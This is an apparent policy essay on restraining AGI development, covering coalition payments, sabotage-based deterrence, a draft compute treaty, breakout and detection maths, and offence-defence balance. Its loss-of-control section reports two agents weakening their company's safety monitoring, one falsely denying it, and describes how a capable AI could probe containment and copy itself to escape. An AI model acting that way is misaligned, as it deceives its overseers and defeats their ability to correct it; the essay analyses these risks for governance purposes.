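Identical players don't need a coalition, since they all want the same level of restraint. If players differ, a coalition can raise the level only if it includes the player who wants the least, and that player would do better by leaving. So without payments between members, no coalition that raises the level is stable.

Payments can change this if they ensure that each member gets at least what it would get by leaving while the others stayed. The coalition can afford that if the members who would lose by leaving would lose more in total than the others would gain. Caparrós and Finus prove that whenever players want different levels of the public good, payments stabilize at least one coalition that raises the level and leaves everyone better off.

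That coalition may be small, as the example of the five owners on Hirshleifer's island shows. When one owner has rocky land, the five build the wall only 2 metres high without an agreement, although 5.2 metres would be best for the island. If they agreed to build to 5.2 metres, the owner with rocky land would gain 5.12 by leaving, because the wall would go back to 2 metres. Any of the other four would lose only 0.18 by leaving, because the remaining owners would still build to 5 metres. Together, those four would therefore pay at most 0.72 to stay in the agreement, much less than the 5.12 that the owner with rocky land would need.

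A deal between the reluctant owner and just one willing owner works. They would choose 4 metres. The willing owner gains 6 and the reluctant one loses 2, so any payment between 2 and 6 suits both. The other three willing owners also gain 6 each and pay nothing. If one of them joined, the three members would choose 4.67 metres. The reluctant owner would then need 3.6, but the two willing members would pay at most 2.2 in total to keep the coalition together.

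Now suppose only one owner is willing and four have rocky land. All five would agree on 2.8 metres. The willing owner would lose 2.88 if the deal collapsed, and the others need only 0.32 each to stay in, so the willing owner can pay all four. But the wall is only 80 centimetres higher than it would be without the deal. In the published version of the paper, Caparrós and Finus (2020) report more generally that the kinds of inequality that make agreements stable tend to be those where cooperation gains little.

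A large coalition can also be more stable than a smaller one. In one of their examples, four players value the good in the proportions 4, 5, 5 and 10. Payments can keep all four in a coalition, but not just the three who value the good least, because the player who values it most has the most reason to pay.

For AGI restraint, the model suggests that a few large payers are more reliable than many small ones. If the United States and China each believed that the agreement would collapse without their money, neither could rely on the other to pay for it alone. If twenty rich states shared the cost, each might expect the rest to carry on without it. The model also assumes that payments depend on compliance. Inspections would still be needed, because a state that could take the money and build AGI in secret would be tempted to do both.

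Donors can also help in kind, by supplying part of a weaker contributor's share directly. Vicary and Sandler (2002), whose work Caparrós and Finus summarise, compared this with giving money. Money works best when the recipient can produce the good more cheaply than the donor. Help in kind moves the weakest-link problem closer to summation, because donors' additions to the weakest contribution add up, and each donor can then wait for the others to contribute.

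If a government wants to stop its companies from building AGI but lacks the means, other states could provide inspectors, customs training or secure data centres. Such help is safer than cash, which could pay for a prohibited project. But other states cannot supply the restraint itself, so if a government wants AGI, they can only offer it something it wants more or convince it that the attempt would fail.

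### Threatening to disable a rival's project

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) sets out the best-known proposal for the second approach, "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM. Under MAIM, states respond to any rival's bid for sole control of advanced AI by sabotaging the project before it succeeds. Their responses can escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centres, and finally to wider hostilities. States that expect this response have little reason to make such a bid.

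The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, but states would mostly threaten to make a rival's AGI project fail, rather than threaten devastating retaliation as in nuclear deterrence. Its main appeal is that it could restrain the strongest states, which no higher authority can police. It also fits the best-shot rule, since one capable rival is enough to stop a project.

The threat of sabotage works only if rivals can tell when to act. Hendrycks has suggested a red line at thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research, which he expects to take months and be visible to others. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that this line comes very late. The process might be faster than he expects, and automation increases gradually, so a state could approach the line in steps too small to justify an attack individually. Hendrycks and colleagues hope the threat will persuade states to accept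 inspections, but MIRI points out that the threat is hard to make credible without the information inspections would provide.

Chips and data centres are the easiest to watch, but watching them doesn't reveal better methods for building AI. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) cites DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that surprised senior American officials because it needed much less computing power than they expected. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* likewise doubts that great powers would recognise the critical threshold before a rival crossed it.

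Poor information causes false alarms as well as missed projects. Suppose that in any year there is a 2% chance that a rival is running a secret project, and that intelligence services would notice such a project 80% of the time but raise a false alarm in 5% of the years without one. Only about a quarter of alarms would then be real, and 50 years would produce two or three false ones. A government that attacked at every alarm would usually attack a rival with no secret project, but waiting for proof might take too long. AI Frontiers adds that each side might strike early because it expected the other to.

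Sabotage may also delay a project without stopping it. MIRI notes that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. Developers can restart a damaged training run from a saved copy. In the war games MIRI describes, American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both but never stopped either. Delay has some value if safety research continues in the meantime. But a state that expects only delay may still go ahead, so deterring it would require threats against targets unrelated to AI, which makes war more likely.

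A state can also protect its project by burying it, spreading it across many sites or cutting it off from outside networks. One reply is that a buried data centre takes years to build and still needs power and cooling, so rivals would have time to object or act before it was ready. That reply is weaker for a project spread over many ordinary buildings. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points to a further difficulty, which is that security has to be good enough to keep criminals and terrorists from stealing the AI, yet poor enough for rival governments to see and disrupt the project.

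In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer critics of deterrence by arguing that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned its lead in AI into lasting dominance. If they are right, superpowers will threaten sabotage whether or not anyone recommends it, and the useful question is how agreed rules and better communication can make those threats less dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly describes escalation as a serious drawback of deterrence but also a danger of an open race.

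Even MAIM's supporters don't expect it to keep the peace for decades. Hendrycks and colleagues present the standoff as temporary, and *Against racing to AGI* predicts that cheaper hardware and better methods will undermine it. MIRI suggests moving the red lines much earlier, to the making of advanced chips and their concentration in large data centres, where states can see more and have more time. Moving the red lines that early leads towards a treaty.

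### The most detailed draft treaty

Scher and colleagues, who also work at MIRI, have written the fullest design, with fifteen articles and a commentary on each. These are its main rules:

| Subject | Rule |
|---|---|
| New training runs | Ban above 10²⁴ FLOP; advance approval and monitoring between 10²² and 10²⁴ |
| Further training of existing models | Ban above 10²³ FLOP |
| Chips | Monitored sites for every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents |
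| Chip production | Tracking from the factory onwards, with possible limits on yearly output |
| Research | Bans or supervision for work on more capable general models, cheaper training, training spread over many sites, and better AI chips |
| Non-members | No AI chips or chipmaking machines from members |
| Withdrawal | 12 months' notice, and removal or destruction of large chip clusters and chipmaking machines |

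The upper limit is strict. DeepSeek-V3, from late 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ by mid-2025. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. People could keep using existing models, but developers could not train them much further.

Few private individuals would own enough chips to need monitoring, because sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running continuously, that many would perform 10²² FLOP in about a week and 10²⁴ in two years.

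The agreement limits research because better methods would otherwise make fixed compute limits useless. Suppose a dangerous system needs 10²⁷ FLOP today. If that requirement fell threefold a year, the rate the draft uses, it would reach 10²⁴ after 6.3 years. If progress slowed to 30% of that rate, as in the AI Futures Model when hardware growth halts, it would take 21 years. A technical body could lower the compute limits immediately, but keeping them lower for more than 30 days would require the Executive Council's approval.

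At first, this council would consist only of the United States and China, and it would act by consensus. Members could request inspections of suspicious sites on another member's territory, with access within 24 hours and up to 20 visits a year. But each visit would need the council's consensus, so either country could block an inspection of its own site. Each would still have its own intelligence services, and any member with credible evidence of a prohibited project could take "protective actions" without the council's prior approval, subject to its later review. Between the two leading powers, the treaty would therefore rest partly on the same threat as MAIM.

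Smaller states would find it harder to refuse. A country that stayed outside could rent computing power from members under supervision, but could not buy chips from them. As with the trade measures of the Montreal Protocol, joining becomes more attractive as more suppliers join. If a non-member tried to build superintelligence anyway, members would begin with diplomacy and sanctions. Sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes would be a last resort, and other members would promise not to retaliate against the state that carried them out.

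The treaty would have no end date. Scher and colleagues think the halt might have to last decades, until alignment research has a record of success over several years and strong controls on misuse are in place. They acknowledge that the halt may not last that long. Leaders who suspected a secret project abroad would have to choose between keeping the agreement and ending it to build superintelligence themselves.

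### Inspectors or locked chips

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) relies more on technology. Its "Compute Pause Button" would combine export and production controls with a register of chips and limits built into the chips. A chip might stop after a set number of operations, communicate only with a fixed group of other chips, or need a new licence at regular intervals. The draft treaty relies first on inspectors, because current chips are not secure enough to monitor remotely. Scher and colleagues think reliable mechanisms could take two to five years to develop, and in 2025 they knew of no significant recent progress.

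Unlike inspections, built-in limits would still work after a state expelled the inspectors, because chips that need a foreign licence would stop running when the licence expired. But a state that has the chips can try to bypass the limits, and Al Ramiah and colleagues accept that the hardware methods are not ready to use.

### Faster than the builder

Breakout time is how long a defector would need to build a prohibited system after breaking the rules. Enforcement works if other states can detect the violation, decide what to do and stop the project in less time. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran used the same idea, with limits meant to keep Iran at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb.

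If the breakout time is B months, the response takes R months and the chance of detection is d per month, the chance of stopping a project in time is

1 − (1 − d)^(B − R).

The table assumes that a response takes three months from detection.

| Breakout time | Detection chance of 1% a month | 10% a month | 20% a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3% | 27% | 49% |
| 12 months | 9% | 61% | 87% |
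| 24 months | 19% | 89% | 99% |

With a breakout time of 12 months and a 10% monthly chance of detection, cutting the response time to one month would raise the chance of success from 61% to 69%. Doubling the breakout time instead would raise it to 89%, because inspectors would have many more chances to detect a violation.

The secret Soviet, Iraqi, Iranian and North Korean weapons programmes stayed hidden for 11 years on average, which corresponds to a slightly less than 1% chance of detection each month. If inspectors did no better against AGI projects, they would miss most of them even with a two-year breakout time. Monitoring the chip supply should make detection more likely, because an AGI project needs a great deal of electricity and equipment that few companies make.

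### What could stay hidden

Scher and colleagues assessed in 2025 how easily states could find undeclared data centres. The table shows their judgements alongside the time a site of each size would need for a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP, an illustrative figure for a prohibited system. The times rely on their assumption about how fast H100 chips can train.

| Hidden H100-equivalents | Time needed now | After a 100-fold improvement in methods | Can others find it? |
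|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 4 months | 1 day | Easily |
| 10,000 | 3.2 years | 12 days | Probably |
| 1,000 | 32 years | 4 months | Unclear |
| 100 | 320 years | 3.2 years | With great difficulty |

At present, a site small enough to stay hidden would be too slow to matter. After a 100-fold improvement, a site with 1,000 chips could finish a training run in four months. That improvement would take about four years at the draft's threefold yearly rate, or 14 years at 30% of that rate. Breakout would also require months or years of experiments, unless the defector already knew what to do.

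Detecting research is harder than detecting data centres. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Inspectors could interview these people, track where they work and protect whistleblowers. These measures would probably expose a large secret programme, but they might miss a few researchers developing a different approach on ordinary computers. Such work could make the chip limits obsolete.

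No comparable assessment from 2026 seems to exist, but outside estimates of computing power from that year are still uncertain. Cottier and Bye knew where the Horinger data centre was, yet the top of their range for it was about four times the bottom. Epoch AI's range for the number of chips smuggled into China is even wider, and its lowest figure would be enough for 29 hidden sites of 10,000 chips each. Governments have better sources than these researchers, but an inspection system would still have to begin with a thorough search for existing chips.

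The draft also assumes that inspectors only have to distinguish training a model from using one. Training needs much faster connections between chips, so slower cables could allow use but prevent large-scale training. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought existing models were not capable enough to speed up AI research much through ordinary use. As models become better researchers, preventing large-scale training offers less protection, and inspectors would also have to check what the models were working on. They warn that this might become very expensive or even impossible.

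### When a great power breaks out openly

A state with enough chips would not need to train in secret. With a million H100-equivalents, it could expel the inspectors and complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about 12 days. China and the United States each have more than a million. Other governments would know immediately, but they would have less than two weeks to agree on a response and carry it out against a nuclear power.

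Scher and colleagues recognise this weakness. If the world dismantled its AI chips and the factories that make them, a defector might need a decade or more to rebuild. They keep the chips so that people can go on using today's AI, and rely on monitoring and the will to act. They also mention stronger safeguards, such as installing switches that would let the United States and China shut down each other's data centres, and placing important data centres in third countries. Expiring licences would also help, but a monthly licence could leave time for a 12-day run.

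The leading powers are much more likely to succeed in restraining other countries than in restraining each other. A middle-sized country would depend on foreign chips, would need years to build its own supply chain, and could not easily resist sanctions or an attack. The United States and China each have enough chips to break out of the agreement and enough weapons to make attacking them extremely dangerous. Enforcement between those two depends mainly on each still preferring the agreement to a race.

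### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The US and Chinese governments discussed AI at several summits in 2026. Talks on AI guardrails earlier in the year ended with nothing signed (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). In September the presidents agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

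Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the US Treasury secretary described an understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Neither side has explained how this will work, as Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Reports of the summits mention no written limit on training runs, chips or research.

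The September channel matches one of the first steps Scher and colleagues recommend, a hotline between the two governments, and could help both sides sort out false alarms. The Shenzhen understanding has less to do with AGI restraint, because it concerns how armies use AI and would not stop either country from building a more powerful system.

Disputes over AI chips and export controls also remained unresolved in Shenzhen (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Export controls keep chips away from China, whereas the draft treaty would normally let members buy chips from one another, and inspectors would watch how they were used. The United States would have to replace its export controls with this inspection system, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would give up the American lead in AI.

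## Would stronger defences make one defector survivable?

Under a strict weakest-link rule, one uncontrolled system causes a catastrophe however well the rest of the world has prepared. In most conflicts, though, the harm an attacker can do depends on the strength of the other side. Suppose a defector's AI competes for influence with the AIs that oppose it. The defector has a units of resources, each k times as effective as a unit held by the defenders, who have d₁ to dₙ. If influence is proportional to effective resources, the defector's share is

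s = ka / (ka + d₁ + … + dₙ).

Every defender's contribution now reduces the defector's share, so defence follows the summation rule. If one country's best defence can protect everyone, as a software fix or a vaccine design might, defence follows the best-shot rule instead.

A defector with 1% of the world's resources gets 1% of the influence if its system is only as effective as the defenders' systems. It gets 9% if its system is 10 times as effective, and half if its system is 100 times as effective. Restraint makes a large advantage more likely, because the defenders have agreed not to build better systems.

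### Using the leaders' head start

The most hopeful case for defence is that careful developers will meet the dangers first. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, separate two effects of cheaper training. The access effect is that more actors can afford any given level of performance. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that any given budget buys a better model, so the biggest spenders move ahead while others reach the leaders' old level.

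Most dangerous capabilities probably require high performance, so the biggest spenders should discover them first, followed by smaller companies and then individuals. In the meantime, leading developers can test their models, warn governments, and use the models to find software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. By the earlier estimates of catch-up time, this period would last about seven months to three years for an outsider with a tenth of the leaders' compute.

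The head start can be much shorter. Developers may not notice a dangerous capability before releasing a model, and the head start ends once they publish the model's weights or someone steals them. Some dangerous models may also need little compute. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, a thousandth of what the language model GPT-3 needed in the same year.

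Even a large lead in capability may not help defenders. Pilz and colleagues note that a very capable protein model might not find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker model. The lead also shrinks where performance approaches a ceiling, though the leaders could still run more copies of their models than anyone else.

The argument is weakest for AI that nobody can control. The leaders could not safely use it for defence, and if they held back from building it, others would catch up. Pilz and colleagues conclude that governments might then have to restrict such models, and that a long pause would need worldwide coordination. So their case for defence doesn't remove the need for restraint where it matters most.

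### Whether a small share stays small

Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) considers what happens if some AIs with goals opposed to ours already exist. The assumption is that whatever such an AI could do to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources could do something analogous and gain about as much. The name comes from game theory, where the first player in some games can adopt any winning strategy the second player might have.

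If the assumption holds, people with 99% of the world's resources can copy whatever works for the other 1%, so the defector's share stays near 1%. Christiano presented the assumption as a premise for other arguments and did not claim it was true. It corresponds to k = 1 in the formula, which requires the defenders to have AI that does what they want and is about as capable as the defector's.

Wei Dai, replying to the post, objected that people may fail to understand a subtle strategy well enough to copy it. An AI that defers to its users' judgement would also repeat their mistakes, which an AI with opposed goals could exploit. Wei Dai added that if strategy-stealing is too hard, or doesn't secure what people really want, it would make more sense to look for another approach, such as getting governments to prevent opposed AIs from arising. Christiano also worried that people would hand their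 resources to an AI that only seemed trustworthy.

Defenders could also keep their influence and still not survive. If a defector's AI makes money by trading shares, the defenders can trade too, but if it releases a deadly virus, releasing another one protects nobody. A group with 1% of the resources might be able to ruin the world even if it couldn't take it over.

### When both sides invest more

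The offence-defence balance is the relative ease of attacking and of defending against attack. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, ask how it changes when attackers and defenders both spend more, as they would if AI made their work cheaper. One of their models concerns software that contains N undiscovered flaws. An attacker with effort A and a defender with effort D search independently, and each unit of effort finds one flaw on average. The defender fixes whatever it finds. The expected number of flaws left for the attacker to exploit is

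min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N.

The table applies this to a program with 100 flaws.

| Flaws the defender finds | Left for an attacker who searches equally hard | Left for an attacker with a tenth of the effort |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 0.9 |
| 50 | 25 | 2.5 |
| 90 | 9 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

When both sides search harder for flaws, the attacker benefits at first, because the two are unlikely to find the same ones. Later the defender benefits, because few flaws are left to fix. But the defender has to find nearly all of them. If the defender has found 90 flaws and a weak attacker has found 9, there is still a 63% chance that the attacker has at least one that the defender missed. The defender does better if both sides use similar AI tools that find the same flaws, and worse if programmers keep adding new flaws.

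Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in ground invasions. France fortified part of its eastern border before the Second World War, and Germany attacked through Belgium. If both countries had had twice the money, France might have closed the gap in its fortifications.

Four conditions together produce this pattern. Fully covering a point must stop attacks there, and a large enough investment must let the defender cover every point. With less investment, the attacker must be able to find a gap. Finally, the attack must do serious damage if it succeeds at any point, and fail if it is stopped at every point.

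Missile defence probably doesn't meet the condition that the defender can cover every point, because a ship's interceptors would get in each other's way. If the defender fires as many interceptors as the attacker fires missiles, and 80% of the interceptors hit, 2 missiles out of 10 get through, and 20 out of 100, so more investment on both sides always helps the attacker. An AGI that looked for new ways to do harm might be similar, since nobody could list all the points to cover.

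History offers only a little comfort. Rates of death in war show no clear long-run trend, which the writer Maxwell Tabarrok took as a sign that the balance between offence and defence rarely changes. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* replies that deaths in conflict do not measure that balance. Nuclear missiles, for example, are far easier to launch than to stop, but states have avoided nuclear war since 1945 by threatening to retaliate. An AI that had escaped its developer's control might not respond to such threats.

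### One gap is enough

Defence can itself be a weakest-link good. Chowdhury (2016) gives the example of terrorism, where any successful attack serves the attackers' purpose, so they follow the best-shot rule and the agencies defending against them follow the weakest-link rule. Clark and Konrad (2007), in *Asymmetric Conflict*, model this as a contest on several fronts, where the defender loses if any one front falls.

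Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta (2018), in *The attack and defense of weakest-link networks*, set out the solution. Each side's chance of winning a front equals its share of the total spending there. Holding every front is worth V to the defender, and a breakthrough is worth v to the attacker. With n fronts, as long as V is at least (n − 1)v, the defender spends V/v times as much as the attacker on each front and holds them all with probability

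[V/(V + v)]ⁿ.

If the defender has five times as much at stake as the attacker, it holds a single front 83% of the time, all of four fronts 48% of the time and all of six fronts 33% of the time. With six fronts, the defender spends as much as it expects to gain. With more than six, it sometimes gives up without spending anything. With eleven, it gives up half the time, and its overall chance of holding every front falls to 18%.

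A defender with much more at stake does far better. If preventing a catastrophe is worth 1,000 times as much to the world as causing one is worth to the attacker, the defender can have a 90% chance of holding all 100 fronts by outspending the attacker a thousand to one. But the world's defence is divided among many governments, which tend to underspend on public goods.

In a laboratory test with 96 students, Kovenock and colleagues found that people playing the attacker can behave differently from the model. Under the model, attackers in this version of the game should have spread their spending across all four targets, but more than half the time they attacked at most one. They attacked all four less than a quarter of the time.

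How much a gap in one country's defences matters depends on whether the harm spreads. If hackers break into one country's power grid, that country suffers most, and others can help it recover. But if a laboratory in one country releases a contagious virus, every country is at risk. Defence against harms that spread is therefore a weakest-link problem, like disease eradication.

### Software

The best evidence from 2026 comes from PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reported OpenAI's account that advanced AI had found two critical flaws in PHP before attackers did. The flaws had existed for years and let outsiders take control of a server without logging in. According to *PHP2Shell* (Popular AI, 2026), AI helped researchers turn them into working attacks and helped defenders test the fixes.

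PHP's developers released emergency fixes on 21 October, and website operators around the world took services offline as a precaution. But news of the flaws had leaked early, and Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that the first attempts to exploit them came on 17 October and became widespread soon after the fixes appeared. SC Media UK reported that by 26 October attacks had succeeded against a researcher's decoy servers, but that nobody had reported mass exploitation.

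This is a success for defence, because the people with the most advanced AI found the flaws and fixed them in time to prevent a disaster. But the margin was narrow. Many servers run outdated versions of PHP, so they can stay unprotected long after a fix exists. Within days, Fadilpašić (2026), in *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug*, described another serious flaw that would get no emergency fix, so defenders had evidently not yet found everything.

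Software may also be easier to defend than other fields. Copying a fix costs almost nothing, and operators can disconnect a server and often restore a damaged one from a backup. A vulnerable website mostly endangers its own operator and users, so the total harm depends on how many sites are unprotected, not only on the worst one.

### Biology

In biology, defence is slower and some harm is irreversible. Nobody can recall a virus after its release, and making and distributing a vaccine takes months even if AI can design one in a day.

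Current AI may help attackers less than many people fear. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. The models' advice does not seem to have made up for the novices' lack of practical skill.

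But the trial is weak evidence about later dangers. The models dated from mid-2025, and in a September 2026 system card Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as reaching its lower risk threshold, which concerns known chemical and biological weapons. The participants were novices, whereas a trained biologist might benefit more from the same advice. The trial was also small. If it had two equal groups and half of the unaided participants succeeded at a task, it could reliably detect only an improvement of more than 20 percentage points. And a defector's AGI might direct robots or skilled employees instead of teaching beginners.

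Some defences don't depend on knowing which virus will come. Pilz and colleagues mention screening orders for synthetic DNA and controlling laboratory equipment, which could stop an attacker who already knew how to make a virus. Clean indoor air and good masks would protect people from many airborne diseases, which comes closer to covering every point of attack. These measures need little or no advanced AI, but they take years to install and have to reach most of the world.

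### Loss of control

Supporters of AGI restraint worry most about an AI system that acts against its developers and that they cannot stop, but this is the danger with the least evidence. ABC News reported in October 2026 that two OpenAI agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and that one then falsely denied it. OpenAI discovered both cases, so they provide some evidence of how control can begin to fail, but little about whether people could contain a system much more capable than themselves.

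Success in containing a weak AI system is poor evidence that a stronger one could be contained. A software flaw stays the same while defenders look for it, but a capable AI could search for gaps in its containment, notice which ones people had closed, and wait for an opportunity. If it copied itself to many computers, shutting down the original data centre would not stop it.

Defenders would still start with nearly all the world's computing power, factories and soldiers, and an escaped system would need electricity and chips. Those advantages could be decisive if the system were only slightly more capable than the defenders' own AI, but if it were far more capable, they might last only until it found a way to use the defenders' resources against them. Nobody knows how large a gap in capability the defenders could withstand.

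### Defending without building

If good defences require advanced AI, restraint may weaken them. Once the leaders stop training better models, they no longer benefit from the performance effect. If an outsider with a tenth of their compute matched their best model, the leaders could still run ten times as many copies, which should be enough to defend against misuse of that model. But a defector that then built a system ten times as effective would cancel out this advantage.

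The leaders could secretly build a stronger system for use only in an emergency, but rivals could not tell this from an ordinary attempt to build AGI, and the reserve system could escape. Narrow tools are a safer compromise. AlphaFold's training compute was a hundredth of the amount at which monitoring begins in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, so a ban on powerful general systems need not stop work on vaccines. The same low compute requirement would also make dangerous biological models hard to ban.

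Restraint also limits what defenders can learn, because they can't test defences against a dangerous system until someone builds one. The head start that Pilz and colleagues describe begins only once a leader has discovered a dangerous capability.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) expect AI to be transformative and to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of its effects will depend more on how people and organisations change than on how quickly AI improves. They take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming that it leads to superintelligence. They call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks, and want to reform institutions so they can cope.

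Stronger defences are useful whoever builds AGI and whether or not restraint holds. The main difficulty is that slow institutions hold back defenders more than attackers. Defenders need thousands of organisations to update their servers, while an attacker can act without persuading anyone. Relying on resilience also makes much more sense if AI remains a technology that people adopt gradually than if one project could build a system that could act on a large scale by itself. Kapoor and colleagues point to a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, which suggests such a system may be some way off. But finding software flaws is a checkable task, so that gap gives little reassurance about cyberattacks.

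Ben Goertzel, who leads the decentralised AI project SingularityNET, goes further and argues against restraint. In *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1*, he doubts that AGI will need giant data centres. If it can run on scattered ordinary computers, inspectors will have nothing obvious to watch and a pause will be unenforceable. The best protection would then be an open network with many participants. Anyone could inspect the network's reasoning, and it would improve faster than any group that broke away. In effect, Goertzel treats safety as a summation good, with every new participant adding to the network's lead.

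Someone could copy the network and give it harmful goals. To guard against this, Goertzel proposes in *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 2* to split the part that guides the network's reasoning into encrypted pieces on many machines. The machines would compute each step together, and none would hold the whole, so a thief who stole a few pieces would get something much less capable. Goertzel accepts that an attacker could still get around this by training an imitation on the network's answers or by corrupting enough of its members, and that the protection would be weak in the early years.

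Goertzel also concedes that defectors remain a problem in biology, where a group with an AI a tenth as capable as the network might still make a devastating weapon. Making the network hard to copy would not stop a defector from building a separate AGI, which would be easier if ordinary computers were enough. The argument also depends on technology that Goertzel's project is still developing. If AGI needs large data centres, governments can watch them, and Goertzel's reason for giving up on restraint mostly disappears.

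### How much better defence lowers the risk

In the earlier four-step example, halving either the number of attempts or the chance that a finished system is catastrophic cuts the 50-year risk of catastrophe from 12% to about 6%. This calculation counts only the first prohibited system that anyone completes. Halving the attempts also lowers the chance that anyone builds such a system within 50 years from 22% to 12%, while better defences leave it at 22%.

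This matters because others would probably follow a defector who succeeded without causing a catastrophe. If they built ten more systems, each with the same independent chance of causing a catastrophe as the first, the total chance of catastrophe would be 22% without any improvement. Halving the attempts would reduce that to 12%, but halving each system's chance of causing a catastrophe, from 50% to 25%, would reduce it only to 21%. For a 90% chance of surviving all eleven systems, each could have at most about a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. Assuming independence exaggerates the difference, since a defence that stopped one system would probably stop others like it. Even so, defences that make a single defection survivable may be far too weak to replace restraint.

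Defences also work best against the defectors who cause the least risk. Pilz and colleagues expect the leaders' advantage to be largest over individuals and much smaller over states. In the example with a small group and a great power, the small group accounts for 0.01 percentage points of the 0.37% yearly hazard. Defences that removed nine tenths of the danger from the small group's systems, but none from the great power's, would lower the total only to 0.36%.

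Stronger defences help more as computing power spreads. If small groups made 100 times as many attempts, they would contribute one percentage point to the annual risk, and the chance of catastrophe over 50 years would be about 50%. The same defences would reduce that to about 21%.

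## What would decades of restraint cost, and who would pay?

While restraint lasts, the world goes without whatever safe AGI would have brought, such as new medicines. This is probably the largest burden, and it falls most heavily on people who are already old or ill. Someone also has to pay for inspectors, enforcement, and compensation for states that would rather go ahead, and the enforcers gain power they could misuse. These expenses and risks are likely to grow as more actors become able to build AGI.

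### What a year of waiting costs

About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%. If safe superintelligence ended all these deaths at once, a year's delay would be about as bad for people now alive as an extra 0.75 percentage points of extinction risk. Carlsmith uses this figure for individuals. For civilisation as a whole, he uses a 0.1% yearly risk of existential catastrophe from causes other than AI, or about 10% per century. Waiting is worthwhile as long as each year cuts the risk from AI by more than 0.75 percentage points on the first measure, or 0.1 on the second. Carlsmith thinks safety research could easily achieve this for some years, though maybe not for decades.

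The exact condition is slightly easier to meet. Let R be the chance that launching AGI now would cause a catastrophe, and b the yearly background risk. Someone who dies while waiting loses only a 1 − R chance of a good outcome, so waiting is worthwhile as long as R falls each year by more than b(1 − R). If R is 50% and b is 0.75%, a fall of more than 0.375 percentage points a year is enough, even for people now alive.

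Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, assumes that safety research reduces R by a constant proportion each year. The yearly gain, rR, shrinks as R does, and waiting stops being worthwhile when R reaches

R* = b / (b + r).

If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, r is 0.105, and R* is 6.6% for people now alive and 0.9% for civilisation. A risk that starts at 20% would take 10 years to fall to 6.6% and 29 years to fall to 0.9%.

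Binder points out that a government may care more about its own survival than about humanity's. If it believed it had a 1% chance of being destroyed each year, it would launch once R fell below about 9%. A new safety technique that cut R from 15% to 5% could therefore lead this government to launch when humanity would do better to wait.

These calculations assume that safe superintelligence would end the background dangers immediately. Carlsmith suspects that the years after its creation could still be dangerous, which would reduce the harm from delay. Delay would do more harm if the world became more dangerous in the meantime, for example because existing AI made biological weapons easier to produce.

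How much people would lose from restraint also depends on what they want from AI. Charles Jones (2025), an economist at Stanford, estimates the largest one-time risk of killing everyone that would be worth taking for economic growth of 10% a year. Under one common assumption about how people value extra consumption, that risk is 33%. If the value of extra consumption falls faster as people get richer, it is 2% or less, or about 25% if AI also halves death rates. People who are already well off would therefore lose mainly medical benefits from delay. A ban that allowed narrow AI for medicine would reduce that loss, though Carlsmith expects such tools to replace less of what general AI could do than their supporters hope.

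### Bostrom's case for short delays

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers only the interests of people now alive. He compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. Suppose people have 40 more years to live on average without superintelligence, and 1,400 if they survive its launch, because medicine could keep them as healthy as 20-year-olds. Launching it immediately then raises life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

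If waiting makes the launch safer, delaying may be the best choice. The table gives some of the optimal delays from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

| Yearly cut in AI risk | Risk starts at 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
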